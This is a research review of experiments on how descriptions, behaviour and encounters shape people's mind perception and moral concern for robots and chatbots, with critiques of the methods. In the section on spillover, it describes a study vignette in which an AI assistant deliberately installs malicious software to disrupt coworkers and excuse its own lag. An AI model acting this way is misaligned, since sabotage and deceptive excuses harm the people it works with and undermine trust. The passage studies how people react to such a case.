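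In Experiment 3, 129 people watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked a man over or ran to help him. They rated the attacker lower than the helper on agency, experience and consciousness, whether it was a robot or a human. But this experiment had no neutral version, and none of the three experiments measured moral concern for the robot, so they don't show whether a robot that hurts someone loses moral standing.

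### Robots that people hurt

In *Seeing the mind of robots* (2020), Küster and Swiderska made the robot a victim. Each of 253 participants saw one picture of a human or robotic figure, with or without a burn on its face. In the picture, a hand pointed a taser at the figure or offered it a flower.

People attributed more mind to figures with burns than to those with unburned faces, and felt more empathy for them. The robot's average mind rating rose only from about 2.1 to 2.35 on a scale from 1 to 7, while the human's rose from about 4.1 to 4.9, though the difference between these increases was not significant. Together with the results from the death-control group in the mining study, this suggests that people deny robots a mind because of how humans use them, not because the robots are damaged.

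Whether the picture showed a taser or a flower had no significant effect on how much mind participants attributed to the figure. But Küster and Swiderska found more dehumanization with the taser, on a scale with items about treating the figure as an object or a means to an end. Participants may have been describing the attitude of the person holding the taser as well as their own. No picture showed an empty hand, so the result can't show whether the taser increased dehumanization or the flower reduced it.

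### When one AI system's misconduct affects the others

Misconduct by one machine can also reduce concern for machines that had no part in it. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested this spillover in two preregistered experiments in *The AI Double Standard*. Some participants read about an assistant that disrupted its coworkers' tasks by deliberately installing malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In the neutral condition, the assistant installed ordinary software following standard procedure.

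In the first experiment, 720 participants read about either a chatbot or a human personal assistant. They rated chatbot assistants in general lower for moral patiency after the sabotage than after the neutral act (3.45 against 3.82 on a scale from 1 to 7). The difference for human assistants in general was about the same (5.53 against 5.89). The paper also reports lower ratings for the offending chatbot, but its printed average is higher after the sabotage (3.45) than after the neutral act (3.23). Three of the four averages for individual assistants are identical to those for the groups, so the discrepancy is probably a copying error.

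In the second experiment, 684 people read about an assistant named Ezal, either an AI or a human, and then rated AIs and humans in general.

| Average moral patiency (1 to 7) | After the neutral act | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Ezal, an AI | 4.89 | 3.64 |
| AIs in general | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| Ezal, a human | 6.45 | 4.76 |
| Humans in general | 6.59 | 6.34 |

Concern for AIs in general fell by 0.63 points, half as much as concern for the AI that had done the damage. Both experiments had a neutral condition, so they show that the misconduct narrowed concern. The published figures for AIs in general in the second experiment give an effect size (d) of about 0.45.

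Manoli and colleagues call the result a double standard because the drop for humans in general was not significant (p = .47). They suggest that people see AIs as much alike but know from experience how much humans differ. The drop in points was significantly larger for AIs. However, ratings of humans varied much less from person to person, so the 0.25-point drop for humans gives a d of about 0.39. A simple comparison based on the published standard errors would make it clearly significant. It was probably not significant in the paper's test because that test combined the spread of the human ratings with the much wider spread of the AI ratings. One human's misconduct may therefore have damaged the standing of humans in general too, though by fewer points.

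People could reasonably use Ezal's sabotage to judge how far to trust similar systems. It's harder to see why it should reduce what other AIs deserve, since an AI's ability to suffer doesn't depend on another AI's conduct. Part of the drop may come from the moral patiency scale, which includes an item on whether AIs deserve respect. People often think that good behavior earns respect, so a participant could rate that item lower and still think it just as wrong to make an AI suffer.

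## Framing a robot before people meet it

People who live or work with a robot usually hear about it before they spend time with it. In most experiments on how people see machines, participants only read about a robot or an AI system and then rate it straight away. A description that changes those ratings may matter much less once the robot is in the room, talking and moving.

In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) studied both situations. In two online experiments, they checked that a robot's description and its behavior each affect mind perception. They then combined the two in a laboratory, where people played a game with NAO, the small humanoid robot. They also measured concern for the robot, because earlier research had linked mind perception to moral concern and Laham had found that framing can change the size of people's moral circles.

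### Two online experiments

In Experiment 1, Mechanical Turk workers saw a photograph of NAO with either a high-mind or a low-mind description. The researchers intended both descriptions to convey the same facts. If they did, this was framing in the strict sense. Participants then rated NAO from 1 ("not capable at all") to 5 ("extremely capable") on the capacities from the 2007 study of mind perception. Of the 110 people recruited, 33 failed attention checks. Among the other 77, those who read the high-mind description attributed more mind to NAO (d = 0.76, 95% CI roughly 0.30 to 1.23).

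Experiment 2 replaced the description with two videos lasting 200 seconds in total. NAO explained and then played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks from one pole to another. In the social version, the robot said "we", waved, nodded, looked back and forth between the player and the game, and said it really enjoyed playing. In the non-social version, it spoke in the third person, gestured only to point, looked only at the game and announced that the player was the 27th person to try it. Viewers of the social robot gave it an average of 2.39 for mind, compared with 1.79 for the non-social robot (d = 0.82).

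Of the 232 people who completed Experiment 2, 170 failed an attention check, which left 62. Those 62 presumably watched the videos more closely than most viewers would, so the effect may be smaller in an ordinary audience.

Neither experiment had a neutral condition, so they can't show which of the two versions changed how people saw NAO. Neither measured moral concern.

### Playing a game with the robot

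For Experiment 3, the team recruited 100 students at Uppsala University and randomly assigned each to one of the two descriptions and one of the two styles of behavior. Participants answered questions about themselves on a laptop, read the description, and then played the Tower of Hanoi with NAO. The robot tracked the disks with its camera and calculated the shortest solution without human help. The disks were too large for it to pick up, so on its turn it told the participant which one to move. The visit took about 25 minutes. The team excluded one participant because the robot's vision system failed.

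After the game, the remaining 99 participants completed three questionnaires in random order. These measured mind perception, moral concern for robots (30 items), and anthropomorphism (for example, how humanlike and intelligent NAO seemed).

Neither the description (p = .53) nor the robot's behavior (p = .34) had a significant effect when all three outcomes were tested together. The two did not significantly interact either (p = .55), so there was no clear sign that the description mattered more with one style of behavior than the other.

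### What the null result rules out

Wallkötter and colleagues do not report effect sizes for Experiment 3, but readers can calculate them from the published means and standard deviations. Participants who had read the high-mind description gave NAO an average of 2.50 for mind, and those who had read the low-mind one gave it 2.31:

d = (2.50 − 2.31) / 0.79 ≈ 0.24

With groups of 49 and 50 people, the standard error of d is about 0.20. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of d, from about −0.15 to 0.64. The same calculation gives the intervals for the other effects.

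| Outcome in Experiment 3 | Effect of the high-mind description (d) | Effect of social behavior (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perception | 0.24 (−0.15 to 0.64) | 0.24 (−0.15 to 0.64) |
| Moral concern | 0.01 (−0.38 to 0.41) | −0.13 (−0.52 to 0.27) |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.58) | −0.09 (−0.49 to 0.30) |

The best estimate of the effect on mind perception is about a third as large in the laboratory as online. But the intervals around the two estimates overlap between 0.30 and 0.64, so a true effect of 0.5 in both settings would fit the data from each experiment.

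The paper's subtitle states that framing and behavior influence mind perception "in virtual but not real-world environments". To support that, the effects must differ significantly between the settings; it isn't enough for one result to be significant and the other not. When Wallkötter and colleagues combined the data from the online and laboratory experiments, neither the effect of the description (p = .069) nor the effect of behavior (p = .107) differed significantly between the settings. The two values of d for the description differ by 0.52, with an interval from about −0.09 to 1.13. The description probably had less influence in the laboratory, but the evidence is weaker than the subtitle implies. The researchers call for a larger follow-up study.

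The researchers' power calculation, which estimates how many participants a study needs, helps explain why the result is hard to interpret. To be conservative, they assumed what they considered a moderate effect (f² = 0.15) instead of the moderate-to-large effects they had found online. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, however, an f² of 0.15 corresponds to a d of about 0.77, almost exactly the online effect of the description. The experiment therefore had a good chance of detecting the description's effect if it was as large in person as online, but a much poorer chance if it was half as large.

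Only Experiment 3, the laboratory experiment, measured moral concern, so there was no online effect on concern to replicate. In that experiment, the two descriptions probably did not change concern by more than about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction.

That rules out an effect as large as the one De Freitas and colleagues found for imaginary robots sent to die in mines (d = 0.57), but not effects the size of those on moral treatment in the larger Corion experiments (about 0.2 to 0.4).

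There is another reason to expect only a small effect. In Experiment 3, participants who attributed more mind to NAO also showed more concern for it (a correlation of .405). Suppose this correlation is entirely causal, which is generous, and the description affects concern only by changing mind perception. The expected effect on concern is then the product of the two:

expected effect on concern = effect on mind perception × correlation = 0.76 × 0.405 ≈ 0.31

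Even if the description had worked as strongly in the laboratory as it did online, its effect on concern would have been about 0.31, which is inside the interval. The laboratory estimate of 0.24 implies an expected effect on concern of only about 0.10. A sample of 99 people would usually be too small to detect either effect.

### Many cues at once

Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that a live encounter gives people many sources of information about a robot's mind, so each has less influence. Someone looking at a photograph relies mostly on the description, while someone playing a game with NAO also hears its voice, watches it move and notices whether its advice is good.

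Suppose people rate a robot by averaging the ratings that different cues suggest. A high-mind description suggests a rating of 4, a low-mind one suggests 2, and every other cue suggests 2. Online, people average the description with one other cue, the photograph, so their ratings are 3 after the high-mind description and 2 after the low-mind one, a difference of 1 point. In the laboratory, they average the description with seven other cues, so their ratings are 2.25 and 2, a difference of 0.25. The description's effect is a quarter as large in the laboratory, even though participants in both settings give it the same weight as any other cue.

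The description made more difference when NAO behaved non-socially (2.48 against 2.15, d of about 0.42) than when it behaved socially (2.54 against 2.47, d of about 0.09). A description may add less when the robot already waves, nods and chats. But the two effects did not differ significantly, and each is based on only about 50 people.

The explanation works less well for the robot's behavior. In the laboratory, the social and non-social robots differed in gestures, gaze, phrases, feedback and several other respects. If people average many cues, a difference in so many of them should still affect their judgments. Participants also saw the behavior for longer than the video viewers did. Yet the effect of behavior on mind perception fell from 0.82 to 0.24, shrinking about as much as the effect of the description. One possible reason is that the team had chosen video scenes that showed every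 difference between the two robots, whereas the laboratory participants had a puzzle to solve and could miss some of the differences.

Wallkötter and colleagues thought of the competing-cues explanation only after seeing the results, and they present it as tentative. The online and laboratory tests of the description differed in several other ways.

| | Experiment 1 (online) | Experiment 3 (laboratory) |
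|---|---|---|
| Participants | Mechanical Turk workers in English-speaking countries | Students at a Swedish university |
| What they saw of NAO | A photograph | The robot itself |
| Task | Reading | Playing a puzzle game with the robot |
| Duration | About 5 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| When they rated its mind | While the description was on the same page | After the game |
| Check that they had read the description | Yes | None reported |

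The researchers consider the difference in participants an unlikely explanation because age, gender and technical background did not correlate with mind perception in the laboratory. But a trait can change how people respond to a description without being related to their average rating. Suppose the high-mind description raises humanities students' ratings by one point and lowers those of engineers, who find it silly, by one point. Suppose also that the low-mind description affects neither group and that their ratings are otherwise the same. Technical background could then show little or no correlation with mind perception even though it determines whether the description works. A sample of students also can't show much about the effects of age.

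They also doubt that the game distracted people from the robot. Participants who took longer to finish did not give significantly different ratings (a correlation of .114), and everyone had read the description before the game began. But completion time may reflect skill at the puzzle more than attention to NAO.

Delay may be the most serious rival explanation. Online participants could look back at the description while they rated the robot, and some may have just based their ratings on its wording. Laboratory participants had to remember a description they had read before the game. If they forgot it, its effect would disappear even if the robot gave no competing cues. Experiment 3 can't separate forgetting from the effect of competing cues because every participant both waited and met the robot.

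### A name and a story for a toy robot

Reading a description of a physical robot can affect how people treat it immediately afterward. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small robotic toy that looks and moves like an insect, with a mallet and timed how long they hesitated. Participants first watched the toy either moving or lying still in an enclosure. The experimenter then fixed it to a board with a magnet, handed the participant the mallet and told them to strike.

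Before the instruction, two thirds of the participants read a short text. One version introduced the robot as Frank, who was friendly, easily distracted and excited since playing with some other bugs. The other called it "this object", which had been around the lab for a few months and had behaved oddly since getting out of the building. The remaining third read nothing.

People hesitated for an average of 5.44 seconds after reading about Frank and 6.06 seconds after reading about the object's experiences, compared with 3.53 seconds without a story. Both differences were just significant (p-values of about .045 and .047) in one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double those values. The clearest result came from a later analysis that combined the two stories and separated moving robots from still ones.

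| Average hesitation in seconds | Story | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Robot had been moving | 5.05 | 4.44 |
| Robot had been still | 6.45 | 2.58 |

The story more than doubled hesitation when the robot had been still, and this difference remained significant after correcting for four comparisons. The difference was not significant when the robot had been moving.

The competing-cues explanation predicts this pattern, because movement gives people something besides the story to judge by. Delay can't easily explain it, since participants in all the story groups read their text just before being told to strike. Darling and colleagues also suggest that the participants who disliked insects may have reacted badly to the toy's insect-like movement, and that its simple movements may have disappointed people who had read that it liked to play. The researchers found the pattern after looking at the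 data and don't report testing whether the story's effect differed between moving and still robots.

Hesitation is a less direct measure of moral concern than a questionnaire about what a robot deserves. People may pause because they are surprised or don't want to break something valuable, and a robot that has been around a lab for months may sound harder to replace. But participants who scored high on empathic concern as a personality trait hesitated longer than those who scored low (6.39 against 3.55 seconds). Among people who had seen the robot lying still, the correlation between empathic concern and hesitation was .37 with a story and −.12 without one. This suggests that sympathy caused at least some of the hesitation.

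The group that read no story was a neutral condition, so the stories seem to have increased reluctance to strike the robot. A more careful comparison would have given that group an unrelated text, because reading anything might slow people down. Frank's story also attributed feelings to the toy, so it provided information as well as framing. The other story mentioned no feelings and increased reluctance at least as much, so people apparently didn't need to read that the robot had a mind.

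### Paying to save a robot

In another experiment with NAO, a humanlike description made people less willing to donate money to save the robot from malfunctioning. This was the first of two studies in *Anthropomorphizing Robots* (Onnasch and Roesler, 2019). Participants read either a humanlike or a functional description of the robot before a cooperative task, and could donate afterwards.

In the second study, the researchers also made clear how useful the robot was for the task, and the difference in donations between the descriptions disappeared. This suggests that people in the first study were paying partly for the robot's usefulness, which a functional description makes more obvious. Someone may pay to repair a dishwasher without moral concern for it, so a smaller donation doesn't necessarily show that a humanlike description narrows concern.

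In both studies, the descriptions had no effect on how humanlike the robot seemed. That agrees with the results for anthropomorphism in the Tower of Hanoi experiment, which also used a cooperative task and asked for ratings afterwards. But the first study shows that a description can affect people's behavior toward a robot without changing how humanlike they find it. Questionnaires about the robot's human qualities could therefore miss some effects.

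### Introducing a robot to children

An introduction can also change how people address a robot without claiming anything about its mind. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues (2016) tested such an introduction on 22 children aged three to seven. In the social condition, an adult called the robot the child's "new friend" and spoke of the two as "you". In the machine condition, the adult called it "the robot" and "it". The wording drew on Coeckelbergh's suggestion that talking to a robot instead of about it can make people see it as a social other.

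The robot was Tega, a fluffy machine that a hidden operator controlled. It looked at odd pictures with each child, such as a giraffe in a dining room, and then led a sorting game. The researchers measured speech, gaze, smiles and courtesy, and asked the children what the robot could think and feel. Two of their questions came close to measuring moral concern, though the study did not measure it directly. After the adult interrupted the robot's last turn to put it in its box, the children said whether the robot should be allowed to finish and whether it was all right to put it in the box.

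The introduction made no significant difference to the children's answers. Overall, 58% thought it was fine to stop the robot's turn and 68% thought it was fine to put it in a box. Some explained that the box was the robot's home. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how much they talked, smiled or laughed, or in whether they said goodbye.

The children did differ in where they looked. While viewing the pictures, those in the machine condition looked at the robot 46% of the time, compared with 34% in the social condition. During one of the robot's turns in the later game, the pattern reversed, with 20% in the machine condition and 49% in the social condition. Kory Westlund and colleagues interpret both results as signs that the social introduction made the robot seem more like a social partner. They suggest that a machine attracts attention because it is new, while a partner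 does so during a conversation. The gaze results are weak evidence because this account could explain a difference in either direction and the study compared many behaviors.

Parents' comments suggest an effect more clearly. Without being asked about shyness, 55% of parents in the social condition said their child had been less shy or more talkative than usual, compared with none in the machine condition. But the recordings did not show that these children talked more.

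The study was too small to settle whether introductions affect moral judgments. With about 11 children in each group, the 95% interval around a difference extends more than 0.8 standard deviations in each direction. The social introduction also had little room to raise some ratings, because every child who answered the question said Tega could be happy. When the adult interrupted the game, she told the robot it was time to "put you away in your box". If she said this in both conditions, as the published procedure suggests, children in the machine condition also heard her address the robot as "you" just before the questions about how to treat it.

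Kory Westlund and colleagues describe an experiment by Stenzel and colleagues in which people did a reaction-time task with a humanoid robot. Beforehand, they heard either that the robot was an active, intelligent agent or that it was a device that merely followed commands. Those who heard that it was an intelligent agent responded faster and attributed more intentionality to it. What people hear about a robot can therefore still affect how they respond to it, even when they do a task together.

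### When the robot explains itself

A frame can also come from the robot. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, Banks and Koban (2021) had a humanoid robot named Ray explain the main rule that guided its behavior. Depending on the condition, the rule was to advance itself, advance others, do what is good, do what is logical or do what is normal. The researchers had derived these rules from 348 people's explanations for the conduct of robots and humans.

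Ray then recounted seven morally ambiguous actions, such as harming someone to protect its friends. Participants rated how good or bad each action was and how responsible Ray was for it, and later rated how much they trusted the robot. These ratings concern Ray as a moral agent. Participants did not rate whether anyone could wrong Ray, so the study can't show whether the frames affected concern for the robot.

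In the video version, 410 American adults watched Ray. The frames had no significant overall effect on judgments of goodness (p = .10), responsibility (p = .60) or trustworthiness (p = .53). The overall effects were also not significant in the face-to-face version, which had 76 students. The COVID-19 pandemic forced the researchers to stop that version early. They had also assigned the frames to sessions of up to six people instead of to individuals, so the study had fewer independent observations than participants.

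Each version of the study produced one exception among the ratings of single actions. In the video version, the frame affected how people judged Ray for harming someone to protect friends. In the in-person version, students held Ray less responsible for trapping a bully if it had said that it does what is normal. In both cases, follow-up comparisons found no significant difference between any two frames. With seven actions, two ratings of each and two versions, there were 28 tests, and one or two would be expected to reach the usual threshold for significance by chance alone.

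Banks and Koban therefore found little effect in either setting. Because framing had no clear effect in the video version, their results neither support nor contradict the idea that a live encounter weakens the effect of framing.

Some participants may have forgotten the frame before they gave their final ratings. In the video version, 66% correctly identified Ray's rule immediately after hearing it. In the face-to-face version, the researchers asked at the end of the procedure, and only 51% chose the right one. The samples and settings also differed, so delay may not explain the whole gap. Still, if about half of the participants couldn't pick the frame from a list of five by the end of the session, a weak effect on their final ratings is unsurprising.

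### Recent encounters with chatbots and robots

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have framed a physical robot, let people meet it and then measured moral concern. The closest recent experiment used a chatbot. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs and a museum to chat for 15 minutes with Jackie, a companion on the Replika app. Half of them had read that Jackie's warmth came from a "deep mind and emotion", and the other half had read that it was a simulation with no mind or emotion behind it.

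Participants rated the mental capacities of AI in general before reading the description and those of Jackie after the chat. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings for experience rose by 0.11 points in the minded group and fell by 0.22 in the mindless group (d of about 0.43). Ratings for agency rose by 0.52 points in the minded group and 0.22 in the mindless group (d of about 0.25). Neither difference was significant, but the sample was less than half the size of that of the Tower of Hanoi experiment. The results are consistent with either a modest effect that lasts through a conversation or no effect.

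The main outcome was how suitable Jackie seemed as a companion, measured on two dimensions. The minded description made people feel more in tune with the chatbot (p = .04) but had no significant effect on whether they felt inspired or improved by it. The minded and mindless descriptions made opposite claims about whether Jackie had a mind, so they gave people different information. The experiment did not measure whether people thought Jackie deserved moral consideration, which is different from wanting its company.

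*'Human-Robot (Fast) Friendship' as a Tool to Improve Attitudes Towards Robots* (2026) suggests that an encounter can change attitudes without any framing beforehand. A friendship-building interaction with a robot improved attitudes by increasing trust and then sympathy, compared with both no contact and merely being in the same room as the robot. If a friendly exchange can do this, a description people read beforehand is only one influence on their attitudes, alongside how the robot treats them. A game in which NAO mostly says which disk to move may build less sympathy than a personal conversation, so the description's influence could depend on the kind of encounter.

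## Why the effect is hard to test with robots, and what a better test needs

In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, NAO's description had no detectable effect on moral concern, but a study of 99 students could easily have missed a small effect. Repeating the experiment with more people would help, but it would leave in place several weaknesses unrelated to sample size. Researchers could fix most of these with little effort.

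### Descriptions that add facts

A description intended only to frame a robot may also tell people something new about it. Wallkötter and colleagues wrote their high-mind and low-mind descriptions to convey the same facts, but they don't report checking what readers inferred from them. If readers of the high-mind version concluded that NAO remembers everyone it meets, and then showed more concern for it, they might have been responding to this supposed ability and not to the wording.

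A pretest can catch such differences. A separate group reads the descriptions and answers questions such as whether the robot stores what people tell it and whether a person controls it. If the answers depend on the description, the researchers rewrite the text. They can also give every participant the same short fact sheet. The pretest questions should cover hardware and software but not feelings, because a high-mind description is meant to change how much feeling people attribute to the robot. Researchers who want a frame that makes no claim about the robot's mind could instead ask people what makes robots similar to humans, or what makes humans similar to robots.

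Wallkötter's team also had no neutral condition. A new experiment could add a third group of the same size, who would read a text of the same length about NAO's height, weight and battery life. This would increase the number of participants by half, which may be why so few robot studies include a neutral condition.

### Participants who guess the purpose

Participants who read that a robot has a rich inner life and then answer questions about protecting it can guess what the researchers expect, and some will give that answer to be helpful. Guessing is especially easy when the description and the questions are on the same page, as they were in the first online experiment with NAO.

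An experimenter in the room can add to the pressure. Reinecke and colleagues asked children to decide how many tokens to give a robot while an experimenter was present, and they acknowledge that the experimenter's presence may have made the children more generous.

Researchers could use a cover story that presents the session as a study of puzzle solving, and mix the questions about the robot with others about the game. Participants should answer in private, and the experimenter should not know which description each participant read. The Uppsala laboratory already made such blinding possible, since a laptop displayed the description automatically.

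At the end of the study, researchers can ask participants what they thought it was about, but they should not exclude those who guessed correctly. Participants may guess the purpose more often after reading a high-mind description than a neutral one, so excluding them could leave different kinds of people in the two groups.

### Attention checks that change the sample

The online experiments with NAO lost 30% and 73% of their participants to attention checks. The timing of these checks matters as much as the number of people who fail them, because checks that come after participants receive different descriptions or videos could remove different kinds of people from each group. In Experiment 1, participants answered four questions about a photograph before they received a description, and anyone who made a mistake was excluded. Those checks left two comparable groups of attentive people,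 but a final question about the robot's role came after the description. In Experiment 2, even the first questions came after participants had watched a video of their assigned version of NAO.

Excluding people who fail a check given after random assignment can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose two groups each have 50 people who would rate a robot's mind at 3 and 50 skeptics who would rate it at 2, whatever they read. Both groups average 2.5. If 25 skeptics in the high-mind group find the text silly, skim it and fail the check, the remaining 75 people average 2.67. The high-mind description seems to have raised the ratings by 0.17 points, although it changed nobody's rating.

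Researchers can avoid this by placing every check before random assignment and then keeping everyone. They can still ask later what the description said, as long as they use the answers only to learn how many people remember it. The same rules should apply in every setting. The laboratory experiment reported no attention check, so only the online sample was limited to unusually attentive people. That difference alone could make the online effect look larger.

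### Manipulation checks mistaken for outcomes

A manipulation check tests whether a description changed what it was meant to change. For a high-mind description, the check measures how much mind people attribute to the robot. Moral concern is a separate outcome and may change far less, as it did when participants read that the AI assistant Corion was sentient.

The online experiments with NAO measured only mind perception. A better test would measure concern in every setting and name it in advance as the main outcome. The questions about concern should come before those about the robot's mind, because rating a robot's capacity for pain could make people think about its welfare. Wallkötter's team randomized the order of the questionnaires, which spreads this influence evenly across the groups but doesn't remove it.

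### Novelty

Many participants will be meeting a humanoid robot for the first time. Their curiosity or unease could outweigh the description they have read, or the description could matter more than usual because they have little other information. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which repeated exposure made robots seem less eerie. An effect in the first 25 minutes may therefore be a poor guide to how people will regard a robot after a month of living with it.

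Inviting some participants back for a second and third session would show whether the effect grows or fades. An easier option is to compare people who have used robots before with people who have not. Wallkötter's team asked participants about their familiarity with robots in general and with NAO in particular. This comparison is less convincing, because the two groups probably differ in many other ways.

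### Robots that contradict their descriptions

Half of the Uppsala students who read the low-mind description then solved the puzzle with the social version of NAO, which told them that it really enjoyed the game. The researchers had expected the robot's behavior to outweigh its description when the two conflicted, but the averages did not show this. Students rated NAO's mind at 2.47 when a low-mind description came before social behavior, and at 2.48 when a high-mind description came before non-social behavior.

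NAO followed a script, but a robot that runs on a large language model composes its own replies, so researchers have less control over what it tells people about itself. When a participant asks how it feels, its answer may contradict the description they read. It might say it is only a machine after being described as having a deep inner life, or say it is happy after being described as having no feelings. People who read the high-mind description may also ask about feelings more often, in which case the description changes the conversation as well as how people interpret it.

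Researchers could script the robot's answers to questions about its feelings and leave the rest of the conversation free. If they don't, they should give the language model the same instructions in every condition and record what it says. Raters who don't know which description a participant read can then count the robot's claims about its feelings. The main analysis should include conversations in which the robot contradicted the description, since removing them would cause the same problem as a late attention check. To study the effect of contradiction, researchers could randomly assign the robot to claim feelings, deny them or avoid the subject.

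### One robot standing for all robots

A result with NAO may not hold for a robotic puppy or a vacuum cleaner. *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* provides some evidence that shape matters little. It analyzes 1,395 stories in which 465 people described how humans might treat robots morally or immorally, and finds that the robots appeared as moral patients about equally often whatever their shape. But because people were asked about moral treatment, the stories show only that they can imagine robots of many shapes as moral patients. They may still care more about some robots than others, and a description may change their concern for some more than for others.

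Results are also hard to interpret when a study uses only one example of each kind of robot, because the examples can differ in other ways. In the study by Yang and colleagues, each of 201 people watched one of three videos of robot abuse, all about 35 seconds long. In one, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell over. In the third, they hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid. The videos differed in the kind of abuse as well as in how human the robot looked, so stronger reactions to the humanoid could be reactions to the taunting.

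A better test would introduce several robots with the same descriptions, have them perform the same task, and report the effect for each. Using three, for example, would show whether a result depends on using the NAO robot, though three can't represent every robot.

### Questionnaires about moral concern for robots

Nomura, Kanda and Yamada (2019), in *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots*, built the scale that the Uppsala team later adapted. It is meant to measure whether people think that a robot matters morally and that others should care for it and protect it. In an online survey of 200 people, the scores predicted whether people intended to help, but the survey did not measure whether anyone actually helped.

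All 30 items in the Uppsala version began with "I would", so participants had to predict their own reactions. A person may expect to treat a robot gently because it is expensive or because roughness is unpleasant, without believing that anyone could wrong it.

The scale is also thinly documented. The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue, checks questionnaires like this one against 13 guidelines for building a scale. Its entry, *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots (MCRS)* (2024), credits the scale with meeting only five. The reviewers found, for example, no definition of moral concern and no list of the final items. The original paper is two pages long, so the researchers may have done some of this work without having room to report it.

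Banks and Bowman (2023), in *Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots*, took a broader approach. Their scale draws on moral foundations theory, according to which people's moral judgments rest on several distinct concerns. It has three items for each of six concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty. The catalogue's entry, HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024), lists all 18 items and records the scale as meeting 12 of the 13 guidelines.

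Some of those items could mislead a researcher studying only moral concern. A driver may agree that a navigation robot "should be obeyed" and "should be admired for its skills" without thinking that it matters for its own sake. Someone else may think it terrible to torture a robot but see no reason to obey it or set it free, and would get a low total. No item directly measures whether people think it is wrong to hurt the robot. Researchers who use the scale should therefore report the six scores separately and add a direct question about harm. Ladak and colleagues used two ratings, how wrong it would be to harm an entity and how much moral concern it deserves. These also work for animals, so researchers can use them to compare animals with robots, which a robot-only scale does not allow.

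Banks and Bowman found that the scale can distinguish judgments about a robot in a particular situation from judgments about robots in general. This makes it especially well suited to live experiments. A description of one robot might change only how people regard that robot, so a researcher who asks only about robots in general could miss the effect.

### Hesitating, switching off and donating

People can express concern for a robot on a questionnaire without giving anything up. A choice that requires a sacrifice should be more convincing evidence of concern, but people can make the same choice for many reasons. For example, people who hesitate when told to strike a small robotic toy could be feeling sympathy, surprise or a fear of breaking it.

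Reluctance to switch a robot off is also hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less willing to turn off a robot that behaved agreeably and intelligently. Someone may be reluctant because the robot seems to have a mind, or because an intelligent machine is useful and they see no reason to stop it. It is also unclear whether switching a robot off harms it, since the owner can switch it on again. The test would be a better measure of moral concern if switching the robot off permanently erased something, such as its memory of the participant.

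Reinecke and colleagues used donations as a measure that required children to give something up. They gave four tokens at a time to 151 children aged five to ten, who could exchange them for a prize or give them away. Each child made this choice for a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock. On average, the children gave significantly less to the rock than to the boy or the robot, but the differences among the boy, the robot and the bear were not significant. Older children gave less to the robot, relative to the boy, than younger children did. Children also gave more to recipients they thought had more of a mind, so donations seem to be related to moral standing.

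Yet some children gave tokens to the rock. They may have been pretending, or trying to look generous in front of the experimenter. Reinecke and colleagues recommend private donations for this reason. People can also give to a robot without feeling moral concern for it. In studies that Reinecke and colleagues cite, people's willingness to give depended on how likable and useful the robot seemed, on social status and on the robot's success in earlier rounds of a game.

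The team planned an adult version of the donation game but did not run it. A separate sample of 156 adults only judged stories in which someone pushed or insulted a boy, a robot or a toy bear. On a scale from 0 to 3, they thought the robot was hurt about as much as the bear (0.76 and 0.86), and far less than the boy (2.27). But they wanted to punish the robot's attacker almost as much as the boy's. The robot's attacker scored 0.37 points lower than the boy's on punishment, and the bear's attacker scored 0.93 points lower. People therefore seem to base punishment on more than how much they think the victim suffered.

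One live experiment suggests a way to reduce the influence of usefulness. In *Preliminary Investigation of Moral Expansiveness for Robots* (2019), 25 students in Japan interacted with a robot and then heard that it had been marked for disposal. Such a robot has no future use, so a participant who gives something up for its sake is probably not protecting a tool. Students who expected more rapport with the robot showed more moral concern for it, but the sample was very small. If each student experienced only one of the two kinds of robot behavior, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more.

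### Anger at people who abuse robots

Physical reactions are harder to fake than answers on a questionnaire. Yang and colleagues used webcams and software to count brief angry expressions on participants' faces as they watched the abuse videos. The two-legged robot drew the most, an average of 0.42 per viewer, compared with 0.06 for the humanoid and 0.01 for the spider.

These counts are so low that a few expressive viewers could have produced the difference. The overall average of 0.16 is about 32 expressions among 201 people. The counts also don't match what viewers reported. Viewers said they felt about as angry about the humanoid (4.12) as about the two-legged robot (4.19), and less angry about the spider (3.04). They reported somewhat more guilt over these two than over the spider, but only the difference between the two-legged robot and the spider was clearly significant.

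Software that recognizes an angry face can't identify what the person is angry about, but written answers can help. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) analyze such answers in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, apparently from the same 201 people, since the number, average age and sex ratio match exactly. The two papers should therefore count as one study.

Many viewers of the two more humanlike robots directed their anger at the abusers. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" A person can have this worry and still think the robot itself doesn't matter morally. Another viewer felt bad for the robot "like it was a mis-treated pet", which sounds much more like concern for the robot. Both viewers might report the same level of anger and support a law against abusing robots.

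*Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) is designed to measure judgments about the person acting. It tests whether observers condemn cruelty to a robot more readily than they praise kindness to one. This is a question about human virtue, so the answer could be yes even if nobody thought a robot could be wronged. To distinguish the two kinds of judgment, researchers could ask separately whether the act wronged the robot and what it reveals about the person who did it.

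### How many participants a test needs

A common formula gives the number of people needed in each of two groups:

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

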